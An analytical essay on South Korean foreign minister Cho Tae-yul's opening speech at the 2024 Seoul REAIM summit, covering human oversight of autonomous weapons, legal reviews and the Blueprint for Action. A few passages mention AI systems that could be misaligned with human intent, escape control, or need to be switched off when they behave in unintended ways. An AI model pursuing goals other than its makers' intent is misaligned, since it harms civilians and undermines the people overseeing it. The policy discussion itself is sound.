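# Cho Tae-yul's opening speech at the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI

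## The Seoul summit and Cho Tae-yul's part in it

On 9 September 2024 Cho Tae-yul, then South Korea's foreign minister, opened the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The Netherlands and South Korea began this series of international meetings in 2023 to discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence and what limits they should accept. Cho's short speech, which the foreign ministry published in English as *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), is of interest mainly as a statement of what he wanted from the meeting. The next day, 61 states endorsed the summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, which expressed their support but created no legal duty.

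### What military AI covers

Steene and Jenks (2023), two legal and policy advisers in the US defence establishment, warn in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* against treating "military AI" as a euphemism for armed machines. They read the term as covering everything from targeting to payroll and the promotion of personnel.

Most of the argument is about two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, such as attacking a particular target, to people who then decide. The line between them is less firm than these definitions suggest. Steene and Jenks describe "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too much and approving its recommendations without thought. An officer who approves every target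 this way adds little to what an autonomous weapon would do alone. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots pointed out that reports of decision-support systems in war had multiplied since the first REAIM summit. Israel had used a system in Gaza that suggested human targets, and the United States had used decision-support systems in Iraq and Syria to identify military objects.

The many other uses are more mundane. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) collects the uses that governments raised in talks before the Seoul summit. In intelligence work, AI sorts large amounts of surveillance data quickly, and some African navies already use it against piracy. In logistics, it helps to manage ammunition stores and estimates when heavy artillery will need servicing. Governments also mentioned cyber defence, synthetic environments for training, and swarms of uncrewed vehicles.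 Documents that try to cover the whole field are probably general partly because a rule designed for weapons makes little sense for maintenance schedules.

### The first summit, in The Hague

In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). REAIM grew out of that request, but the summit that followed was broader, covering all military AI, and less ambitious, ending in a non-binding statement. Hoekstra (2023), then the Dutch foreign minister, acknowledged the change of approach in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, telling delegates that their work differed from traditional arms control and had more to do with managing risk.

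South Korea joined through bilateral diplomacy. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte had signed an accord in Seoul in November 2022, and Kang (2023) reported in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* that the summit was one of the measures to carry it out.

About 2,000 people attended the summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published in the law and security journal Just Security, described two tracks: a programme of about 25 public panels run by different institutions, and a closed meeting on the second day for representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers. Diplomats call this format "multi-stakeholder", meaning open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The organisers kept it for Seoul.

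The 2023 summit produced a list of 25 points, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). Its supporters recognise that a state that adopts AI too slowly may put its forces at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough testing may cause harm by accident. They promise to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. They also stress "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", while acknowledging that people have limited time and capacity. Human oversight means that people supervise what a system does, but the text doesn't specify how closely. Cho used the same phrase in Seoul.

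In the operative part, supporters invite states to write national strategies, call on companies to share good practice, and ask research institutes to propose practical solutions. It prohibits nothing and provides no way to check what anyone does afterwards. Just Security found it "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures", which is fair, though the vagueness may have helped win support from China as well as the United States.

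Hoekstra spoke of more than 60 endorsing countries at the close, but Just Security counted 57 a month later. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but were not among the endorsers. Just Security's *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, published shortly before the Seoul meeting, attributed this to caution about building norms outside the United Nations. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

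### Two parallel efforts

Governments were working on overlapping questions in two other places, and the wording of Cho's speech is easier to judge with both in view.

The older effort takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts has met under the treaty since 2016 to discuss autonomous weapons. The group produced 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but has struggled to go further, partly because it works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

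Seventy-five member states took part in the group's second session of 2024, which ended on 30 August, ten days before Cho spoke. In *Chair's summary* (den Bosch, 2024), the group's Dutch chairman reported broad support for a "two-tier approach". States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law that limits how wars are fought, including the Geneva Conventions) and regulate the others. Many delegations also welcomed a text on legal reviews, in which a state checks that using a weapon would comply with international law before it does so.

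One of the main disputes was over whether to write "human" in front of "control". Many delegations wanted the word added, while others replied that agreement went no further than "control" alone. Cho's wording therefore matters somewhat, since he spoke of human oversight and never of human control, the stronger term. Its significance is limited, though, because "human oversight" was already in the Call to Action, and a host with a delicate document to deliver had good reason to keep to phrases that states had accepted before.

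Varella (2024) gave a much bleaker account of the same week in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, written for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will. She wrote that the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome. The two accounts are compatible, because broad support is not enough for a decision under a consensus rule. Just Security listed South Korea, with Japan, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, among the military powers opposed to any new legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. So when its foreign minister called for norms in Seoul, he represented a government that did not want a new treaty on the most contested part of the subject.

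The United States led the second effort, a Political Declaration on how armed forces should use AI and autonomy responsibly. It brought a draft to The Hague and finished the text in November 2023. The declaration is also non-binding, but it is much more specific than the Call to Action. Its ten measures include legal reviews, supervision by senior officials of systems whose failure would have grave consequences, training for the people who use or approve AI, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks present these measures as best practices that do not change states' legal obligations.

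Support for the Declaration grew quickly at first. Thirty-two states had endorsed it on 1 November 2023, and 47 had done so later that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). By the eve of the Seoul summit, 54 had endorsed it. The endorsing states held their first plenary in March 2024 behind closed doors, which, according to Just Security, would let officials speak more freely than at the United Nations. REAIM, by contrast, was the only forum where industry and academia could discuss the whole range of military AI with a large and varied group of states.

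### South Korea as host

Park Jin, Cho's predecessor as foreign minister, announced at the close of the Hague summit that South Korea would host the next one. According to Kang's report, Park explained the decision by calling his country a leading Asian nation in AI development and citing the threat from North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. He also noted that Seoul had hosted similar events, the Nuclear Security Summit in 2012 and a conference on cyberspace in 2013. The Dutch ambassador in Seoul, Joanne Doornewaard, saw the two countries' partnership as a model of how small and medium-sized countries can start an international discussion.

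This was close to how the Yoon government liked to present South Korea. Its slogan, "Global Pivotal State", which Cho used in the speech, expressed an ambition to help shape international rules. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) calls it a key foreign-policy initiative of the administration and ties it to Yoon's proposals for a new "digital order", which began in New York in September 2022. Seoul had already hosted an AI summit in May 2024, which produced the declaration that Cho cited for civilian uses. The REAIM meeting gave the government a similar role in military AI.

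Cho had a background as a negotiator. He began his diplomatic career in 1979, according to the Asan Institute's *Participant Biographies*. He spent much of it working on trade, and in Geneva he chaired a World Trade Organization panel in a dispute between the United States and the European Union over hormones. From 2013 to 2016 he was vice minister of foreign affairs, and from 2016 to 2019 he was ambassador to the United Nations, where he also chaired the Peacebuilding Commission. Yoon appointed him foreign minister on 10 January 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appoints Cho Tae-yeol as New Foreign Minister*, which spells his name differently. He had been in office for eight months when he opened the summit, and had inherited the commitment to hold it.

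Cho Tae-yul remained foreign minister after Yoon, the president who appointed him, lost office over his December 2024 declaration of martial law. Snyder (2025) writes in *South Korean Foreign Policy in a Polarized World* that Cho vocally opposed the declaration in cabinet and continued to run foreign policy through the political paralysis that followed. His successor, Cho Hyun, took office on 19 July 2025, according to the *Profile* published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two days later, Cho Hyun apologised for the political misuse of diplomacy under Yoon, The Korea Times reported in *New FM Cho regrets diplomacy was politicized under previous gov't* (2025).

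### The meeting in Seoul

In the first half of 2024, the Dutch and South Korean governments prepared for the summit by holding five regional consultations with local partners: one in Singapore in February, one in Istanbul and one online in May, and one each in Nairobi and Santiago in June. Afina, who attended all five for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found wide agreement that military AI must comply with international law and that people must stay accountable for it, but no consensus on what "responsible" means. The Netherlands had meanwhile set up a Global Commission of experts, with a two-year mandate to write guidance for governments.

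The summit took place on 9 and 10 September. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised it, and the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted it. Kenya and the United Kingdom seem to have joined late, since the foreign ministry named only the Netherlands and Singapore when it briefed diplomats on 1 August.

That briefing, which the ministry summarised in *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024), also gave the topics of the three plenary sessions: the implications of AI for international peace and security, the responsible application of AI in the military domain, and its future governance. Cho's three requests to the summit (assessment, application and anchoring governance) follow the same order. He gave memorable labels to an agenda that had been public for more than a month. Just Security reported that a group of 35 countries, including China,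 had agreed the text of the Blueprint in advance, so the speech could explain and promote it but came too late to change much of its wording.

The organisers held 47 breakout sessions alongside the plenaries, with contributions from 62 organisations, and two special sessions in which technical experts spoke to policymakers. Korean companies showed their systems in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel and, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs report *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), promoted their products to visitors. On the second day, Cho chaired a ministerial roundtable with government representatives from over 90 states.

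On the opening day, the ministry announced that more than 2,000 people had registered, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024). At the end, it counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level, according to Daum's article. China sent a delegation, but Russia was again absent. The organisers had not invited it because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

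Cho spoke for the hosts at the opening session, followed by the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and by Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, who spoke for the co-hosts. Cho gave two more speeches during the summit, which can easily be confused with the first. In his *Welcome Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), at the reception on the first evening, he talked about the computers that beat human champions at chess and Go. In his *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he listed dangers such as unintended escalation and algorithmic bias, but also expressed hope that AI might reduce harm to civilians. The opening speech contains none of these examples.

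## How the speech describes the promise and dangers of military AI

Cho's hopeful remarks at the start of the speech were about AI in general, not its military use. He told the delegates that AI could transform daily life and that its advance brought "the excitement of innovation and opportunities" along with questions about where it would lead. He then turned to armed forces, where he said AI was developing "in ways we could scarcely have imagined".

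Official summaries were less precise about this. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Cho saw both innovation and challenges in the military use of AI. The Ministry of National Defense, in *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024), quoted him as saying, "Although AI in military applications can foster innovation, it also brings numerous challenges." That sentence does not appear in the English text of the speech. The quotation looks like a paraphrase of the foreign ministry's summary.

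### From Talos to the field commander

Cho's first image was Talos, the bronze warrior of Greek myth. Since then, he said, people had been fascinated by machines that "both resemble us and protect us". In the story, the smith god Hephaestus builds Talos to guard Crete, and the giant marches around the island three times a day, throwing boulders at enemy ships. The historian of science Adrienne Mayor traces the tale to the poet Hesiod, around 700 BC, and counts it among the earliest conceptions of a robot (Stanford News, 2019). Talos also fits the modern definition of an autonomous weapon, since he picks out and attacks ships without further orders. Some scholars reject the comparison, including the historian Minsoo Kang, who thinks the Greeks saw a living creature that only looks like a machine to modern eyes (Smithsonian magazine, *Was Talos, the Bronze Automaton Who Guarded the Island of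 Crete*).

Cho left out the end of the story, in which the sorceress Medea bewitches Talos into grazing his ankle, his only weak spot, and he collapses. In other versions, she persuades him to let her remove the bolt in his ankle by promising him immortality. Mayor concludes that someone will always find the flaw in an advanced machine, and that its makers may not foresee how it will behave. Either lesson would have suited a summit on responsible AI, but Cho used Talos only as a contrast to today's military AI, which he said "goes beyond mere imitation".

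Cho then said AI was turning into "our strategist, field commander, and soldiers", and that it was often hard to tell these roles apart. He didn't explain why. He may have meant that one system can now find a target, recommend an attack and carry it out, jobs that armies traditionally give to different people.

Taken literally, the sentence puts AI in command, but even accounts from two years later describe a role closer to doing staff work very quickly. The foreword to a US Army War College monograph by Pfaff (2026) describes systems that detect patterns, generate explanations and recommend courses of action, and treats when commanders should trust them as an open question. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, cite a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System software so that 20 people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote US admiral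 Brad Cooper's promise that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

That promise resolves less than it seems to, because if 20 people handle the work of 2,000, each has far less time to question any one recommendation, and automation bias becomes harder to resist. Cho's image exaggerates AI's formal position in an army but may fairly describe its influence. In a 2025 note, the Global Commission (GC REAIM) warned of "inflated expectations" and called for frameworks that separate what AI can do now from speculation about what it might do later, a distinction Cho's sentence does not make.

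Cho then turned from technology to geopolitics. He said recent years had seen "the most serious acts of aggression", which challenged the foundation of the rules-based international order. He named no aggressor, but he most likely meant Russia, which had not been invited to the summit because of its invasion of Ukraine. As host, he had reason not to name Russia, since he wanted endorsements from as many governments as possible and a Chinese delegation was in the room.

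Cho concluded that uncertainty in both technology and geopolitics made it "all the more imperative" to set norms for responsible AI, which would protect international peace and security and preserve human dignity. The weak point in his argument is that he did not address how hostility between states, which makes common rules more necessary, also makes them harder to reach.

### The Geneva Conventions as a precedent

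After making his three requests to the summit, Cho cited the Geneva Conventions, which had turned 75 the month before, as an encouraging example of what states could achieve "when united by a common purpose". Unfortunately, he said, the conventions came only after world wars that had killed countless people. He wanted governments to find the same unity on AI and write the norms "before our time is up".

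This account simplifies the history. States adopted the first convention, on wounded soldiers, in 1864 and revised it in 1906 and 1929. In 1929 they also added a treaty on prisoners of war. According to *The origins of the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, a history by the International Committee of the Red Cross, three of the four 1949 conventions grew out of existing treaties. Only the fourth, on civilians, was entirely new.

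The history of that fourth convention supports a better argument than the one Cho made. In 1934, five years before the Second World War, a Red Cross conference in Tokyo approved a draft treaty to protect enemy civilians in the territory of a country at war or under its occupation. Governments refused to call the diplomatic conference that could have adopted it.

The comparison is weaker on legal force. The Geneva Conventions are binding treaties, which 196 countries eventually ratified, as Euronews (2019) noted on their seventieth anniversary. The Seoul summit was working towards a document without legal force. Even the first convention was a binding treaty. Genève internationale's *The Geneva Conventions*, by the ICRC historian Daniel Palmieri, records that it had ten articles and that 12 states signed it at once. This weakens a reply Cho's defenders could make, that rules have to start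 somewhere and that the law of 1949 took 85 years to build.

The 1949 conventions also differ in subject from most arguments about military AI, which are about whom to attack and how to decide. The conventions mainly protect people who are not fighting or can no longer fight, such as prisoners, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands. Treaty rules on attacks barely changed between 1907 and 1977, when states updated them in additional protocols to the conventions. Those protocols would have been a closer precedent for Cho, but not an inspiring one, because they took 28 years. Palmieri writes that people saw the need for them right after the conventions were concluded in 1949.

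States have occasionally regulated a weapon before it was used in war. In October 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the same treaty under which the talks on autonomous weapons are now held. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls this the first time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before its use on the battlefield. The earlier ban was on exploding bullets, according to the ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998). Cornelio Sommaruga, then president of the ICRC, had pleaded for the laser ban in terms close to Cho's, saying the weapons "should be banned before the disaster begins." Inter Press Service, which reported his words, also mentioned unsubstantiated claims that armies had already used such lasers.

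Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC, explains how blinding lasers came to be banned. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings on the technology and the injuries it would cause. In 1995 a Chinese company began marketing a portable laser with a leaflet that advertised injury to an enemy's eyes. The US Army was also about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre. These developments ended much of the indifference. The United States, the only country to openly oppose a new protocol that January, reversed its policy in September. Negotiators banned use and transfer but not production, because a production ban would have required intrusive inspections.

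Much of this would be hard to repeat with military AI, which has many unrelated uses, whereas a blinding laser is one device with one gruesome effect. By September 2024 it was also too late to act before AI was first used in war. At the summit's opening panel, General Lee Young-soo, chief of staff of South Korea's air force, said that AI had already transformed the battlefield in Ukraine and in the war between Israel and Hamas, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). The laser ban is good evidence that states can forbid a particular weapon before it is used, but much weaker evidence that they can set general norms for a technology already used in war.

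Others had cited the same urgency in arguing for stronger measures. In April 2024 Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, told a conference in Vienna that autonomous weapons were the "Oppenheimer moment" of his generation, referring to the physicist who led the development of the first atomic bomb. Stop Killer Robots saw the attendance of 144 states as a sign of growing agreement that legally binding rules were needed. Cho's government also worried that time was short, but it did not want a treaty imposing such rules.

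### The Hawking quotation

Cho closed by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking: "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history." The quotation adds that it might also be the last, unless people learn how to avoid the risks. Cho's wording is accurate, but Hawking wrote the lines with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They appeared in *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), published in The Independent on 1 May 2014.

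They were writing about all kinds of AI, especially machines that might improve their own design until they far surpassed people. They argued that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

Most of Cho's earlier warnings concern what people might do with AI, such as spreading weapons of mass destruction or misusing it in war. The quotation raises the possibility that humanity might not survive the technology. Cho had also said in the middle of the speech that AI must never "pose a threat to human civilization". He did not explain in either place how military AI could lead to such an outcome.

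In the article's next sentence after this warning, Hawking and colleagues note that armed forces were considering autonomous weapons and that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. Cho stopped before that awkward proposal, but he need not have left it out deliberately, because the line about the biggest event in history makes a natural ending for a speech.

### Where the benefits are

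Cho asked the summit for "a balanced understanding" of what AI means for peace and security, but his own speech is poorly balanced. He warned of the spread of weapons of mass destruction, damage to international peace, a threat to civilization, misuse, and machines making life-and-death decisions without appropriate oversight. He described the benefits with little more than the words "potential" and "opportunities" and the image of a bronze giant who protects people. He did not name any military task that AI would do better or anyone it would keep safer.

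Cho only hinted at the war between Russia and Ukraine, but the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, named it in his welcome speech at the same session. He said a Ukrainian drone using AI had worked like "David's slingshot", the weapon the young David uses to kill the giant Goliath in the Bible. Kim was therefore presenting military AI as something that helps a weaker country resist a stronger one. Reuters' *South Korea summit to target 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* explained that Ukraine hoped AI would help its drones cope with signal jamming and operate in larger groups.

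Kim also called military AI a "double-edged sword" that greatly improves what armed forces can do but causes harm if people abuse it, a phrase that appears in none of Cho's three speeches at the summit. Both men saw a need for norms, and Kim promised that his ministry would work with other countries to uphold ethical standards. Kim's image puts the danger in the person holding the sword, whereas Cho's image of AI as a strategist and field commander puts it in AI taking over part of the judgement.

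Cho gave his own list of benefits only when he closed the summit the next day, saying that AI could make operations more precise, reduce harm to civilians and make peacekeeping more efficient. He also warned of unintended escalation, failures caused by bias in algorithms or systems, and "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent". In AI safety research, misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended.

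Nearly all of Cho's description follows REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024), the document he was presenting, which includes precision, the protection of civilians and peacekeeping among the benefits, and bias and escalation among the risks. Cho added the word "misalignment", for which the Blueprint's nearest phrase is "unintended consequences". This addition partly explains the Hawking quotation, because an AI system that directs force and pursues the wrong goal could cause a catastrophe.

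The benefits deserve some caution too. More precise attacks harm fewer civilians only if the number of attacks stays roughly the same, and software that lets a small team do the work of thousands also makes it easier to attack more often. Cho also omits what may be the most obvious benefit for any army, keeping its own people out of danger. The Pathways to Action, the document of the third REAIM summit in February 2026, lists that benefit first.

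### A new era or a familiar problem

On the summit's first morning, Cho spoke of a new era and of developments that people could scarcely have imagined. He gave a calmer account at the reception that evening, telling guests that the challenge of military AI might seem novel but was "rather familiar". He said people had turned almost every invention to military purposes, and AI was "the newest addition, admittedly a powerful one". He described the remaining task as the "classic mission" of using new technology wisely.

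The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because the technology may be new while the political task of restraining it is old. In his toast, Cho also predicted that within a decade AI would have military uses "that we cannot even fathom at the moment". He repeated a warning from the Dutch government's text of the 2023 Call to Action that AI will "drastically impact" the future of armed forces, and added that the effect could be devastating if left unchecked.

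The choice between the accounts still affects what governments should do. If AI is one more military invention, governments mostly need to apply existing law to it through legal reviews, testing and training. If it is becoming a commander, existing law may not be enough, because that law assumes that people make the decisions. Seeing AI as one more invention is also hard to reconcile with Cho's hope of writing the rules first, because the rules for most inventions came after the war. Blinding lasers and exploding bullets are famous because they are exceptions. Cho's practical requests to the summit fit the toast better than the talk of a new era.

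## What the speech asks governments to do

Cho wanted the summit to promote worldwide debate on what he called the "three A's": assessment, application and anchoring governance. Taken literally, this is a request for governments to talk, but the examples he gave under each heading include more demanding requests.

The headings follow the summit's three plenary sessions, and REAIM's Blueprint has the same three parts, in paragraphs 1–6, 7–12 and 13–20.

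Much of the Blueprint's content came from earlier documents. On the opening day, a senior South Korean official told Reuters that it would reflect principles already laid out by NATO, the United States and others. The next day, officials acknowledged that it covered much of the same ground as the US-led Political Declaration, according to Lee in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. In 2021 NATO members endorsed six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Most of them reappear in paragraph 9 of the Blueprint, which lists what responsible use involves. The Political Declaration, which Steene and Jenks reproduce, gives disengaging or deactivating a misbehaving system as an example of a safeguard. The Blueprint notably omits this example and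 refers only to safeguards in general.

With the agenda already set, Cho's own wording matters mainly where it is narrower or firmer than the text that governments endorsed.

### Assessment

Cho wanted governments to reach a shared understanding of how AI affects peace and security, and to derive from it "the minimum guardrails necessary to prevent devastating consequences". In practice, they would compare what they know about particular military uses before deciding which to rule out. The Blueprint begins this work. It lists benefits and risks, then singles out five uses for special attention without explaining the choice: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

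As examples of guardrails, Cho said AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, undermine international peace and security, or threaten human civilization. Only the first describes conduct that an official could recognise and forbid. A general deciding whether to buy a targeting system learns little from a rule against undermining peace, since most governments believe their own weapons help to keep it.

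The Blueprint covers peace and security in paragraph 1 and weapons of mass destruction in paragraph 5, where it also mentions terrorist groups. It contains nothing like Cho's warning about civilization. It is also softer in tone. Cho said AI "must not" help to spread weapons of mass destruction, while the Blueprint's supporters "stress the need to prevent" this.

Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that the Blueprint laid out what kind of risk assessments governments should make. He overstated what it contains. The text mentions testing and "risk reduction measures" but describes no assessment. REAIM's Pathways to Action gave more specific advice in 2026. It recommends considering legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment and updating the assessment as systems and threats change.

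### Application

On application, Cho asked the summit to "carefully break down what it means to be 'responsible'" and to begin turning principles into "concrete actions". He named legal review, human oversight of autonomous weapons, and safeguards against misuse.

The Blueprint contains fewer actions than this might suggest. Most of its paragraphs begin with verbs such as "affirm", "recognize" and "stress". Three begin with "commit", and these commit supporters to further discussion, cooperation on training and expertise, and continued dialogue. Cho seems to have seen the problem. He had asked the summit in his opening speech to begin turning principles into action, and when he closed it the next day he said almost the same thing, that the focus would now be on "translating principles into concrete actions".

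Cho did not elaborate on misuse. Paragraph 6 of the Blueprint calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, but does not specify who those actors are or who would decide. It adds that these measures should not undermine fair access to AI outside the military, probably to reassure countries that worry about export controls.

### Legal review

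Of Cho's three measures, legal review has the firmest basis in existing law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that updated the Geneva Conventions, applies when a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" breach the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state, according to the text in the ICRC's casebook. The review therefore covers more than international humanitarian law.

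Each state chooses its own review procedure. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a standing committee or a single defence official can do the work. The reviewers need to know the law and understand the technology well enough to follow the test results. According to an ICRC factsheet, they can approve the weapon, stop the project, require changes or restrict how the armed forces may use it. For example, they might approve a drone for use against warships on the open sea but not for use in a city.

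AI makes such reviews much harder. Tests may show that a system reliably distinguishes fighters from civilians, even though no one can explain how it does so. Buchan writes that compliance in that case "may be more luck than judgement". The training data may not reflect the conditions in which an army uses the system. An enemy could alter the appearance of a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. A system that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the version the lawyers approved. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, whereas Australia's guidance extends reviews across an autonomous weapon's whole life.

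Buchan suggests that if the engineers cannot settle these doubts, reviewers may have to limit a system to defensive tasks, predictable surroundings, or use under constant, direct human control. A proper legal review could therefore lead to a stricter requirement than the human oversight Cho mentioned next.

The larger problem is that few states do the reviews. More than 170 states belong to the Protocol, but a 2019 article cited by Buchan found that fewer than 20 were known to conduct them. Many reviews are also secret, so outsiders cannot judge how rigorous they are. The United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, review weapons without accepting that customary law obliges them to. Buchan argues that all states have a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. The ICRC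 takes a similar view. That argument would have been useful to Cho, who praised the conventions later in the speech without connecting them to legal review.

In paragraph 11, supporters of the Blueprint "encourage the development of effective legal review procedures". A treaty already requires this of most states, but the encouragement may still be useful because so few comply. South Korea had worked on legal reviews before, joining Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2022 to propose principles and good practices at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The 2026 Pathways to Action is more direct than the Blueprint, inviting states to "conduct legal reviews" of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI.

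### What "appropriate human oversight" allows

Cho called for mechanisms to ensure that autonomous weapons do not make "life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight". This wording allows a weapon to select and attack people under appropriate human oversight, so it is not a call to ban such decisions.

How much supervision this requires depends on two vague words. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, sets out the categories in American policy. With a human "in the loop", a weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it needs no further intervention after activation. "Oversight" fits "on the loop" best, but it can also describe something more distant. In the Political Declaration,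 senior officials "oversee" the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, and nobody expects them to watch each attack.

"Appropriate" is an even looser term. The US military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2018 government paper quoted in the primer calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is sensible because a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles may have only seconds, and asking an officer to approve every shot could defeat the purpose of the system.

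Cho's phrase is so broad that almost any arrangement can qualify. Under US policy, a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposed law that tries to be more exact. It would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. Cho's phrase could include all of these measures but doesn't specifically require any of them.

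Governments have not settled the matter since the speech. In November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that states in the Geneva process could not agree that week on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### A drone and a list of targets

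Cho's clause applies to autonomous weapons and omits decision-support systems. A hypothetical case shows why this matters.

Suppose an army is looking for rocket launchers hidden around a town. One officer sends a drone to patrol a valley for two hours and attack any vehicle that matches a launcher's profile. At headquarters, a program searches satellite images and intercepted calls, then gives another officer a list of 40 suspected launchers. She approves each target before a pilot attacks it. Both systems mistake a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a launcher.

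In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute distinguish direct from indirect risk. The drone poses a direct risk because it attacks the lorry unless something stops it. The risk from the program is indirect, since its mistake causes harm only if the officer accepts it and the pilot acts on her approval.

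Cho's clause clearly covers the drone. It leaves open whether the officer's decision to launch is enough oversight, whether someone must watch the drone's video and be able to call off the attack, or whether a person must confirm each target. It also leaves open what should happen if the enemy jams the video link, which is one of the situations armies want autonomous weapons for.

The program falls outside the clause, because a person makes the final decision. But if the officer works through the list in ten minutes, she has 15 seconds for each vehicle. A colleague watching a single drone might examine the lorry more carefully. Automation bias makes this worse. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch warns that decision-support systems can "degrade rather than augment" the judgement that compliance with the law depends on.

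Legal review would not necessarily close the gap. The drone is a weapon, so Article 36 applies. Buchan argues that a program that recommends targets also needs review as a "means" of warfare, because it directly affects an army's offensive capability even though it is not a weapon itself. He applies this argument to Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel used in Gaza to identify people and buildings as possible targets. However, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review such a program unless the program was an integral part of a weapon.

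A system can also move between categories. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode, a person decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system decides alone. Cho's clause seems to apply to a Patriot battery in one mode but not the other.

Cho offered his measures as examples, and his call for legal review was not limited to autonomous weapons. Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint also explicitly covers decision-support systems. But guidance on the human role in using them came only with the 2026 Pathways to Action, under which such systems "should support, not replace" human judgement. The appropriate degree of human involvement depends, among other things, on the function, the setting, and the training and fatigue of the people involved. This is a clear improvement, but the officer still wouldn't know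 from it how long to spend on each vehicle.

### Stronger words for nuclear weapons

The Blueprint is stricter about nuclear weapons than about force in general. In paragraph 5, its supporters call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" for any action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the principle to software that only supplies information to the people deciding. Cho's clause on autonomous weapons does not cover such software, and his speech mentions weapons of mass destruction only in connection with their spread.

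Paragraph 9(e), on military AI in general, is more tentative. It calls for "appropriate human involvement", with measures that "relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". A training course on supervising drones would arguably fit this wording without guaranteeing human control. Brekelmans told Lee that the Blueprint set out "important conditions such as human control", which describes the nuclear paragraph better than this one.

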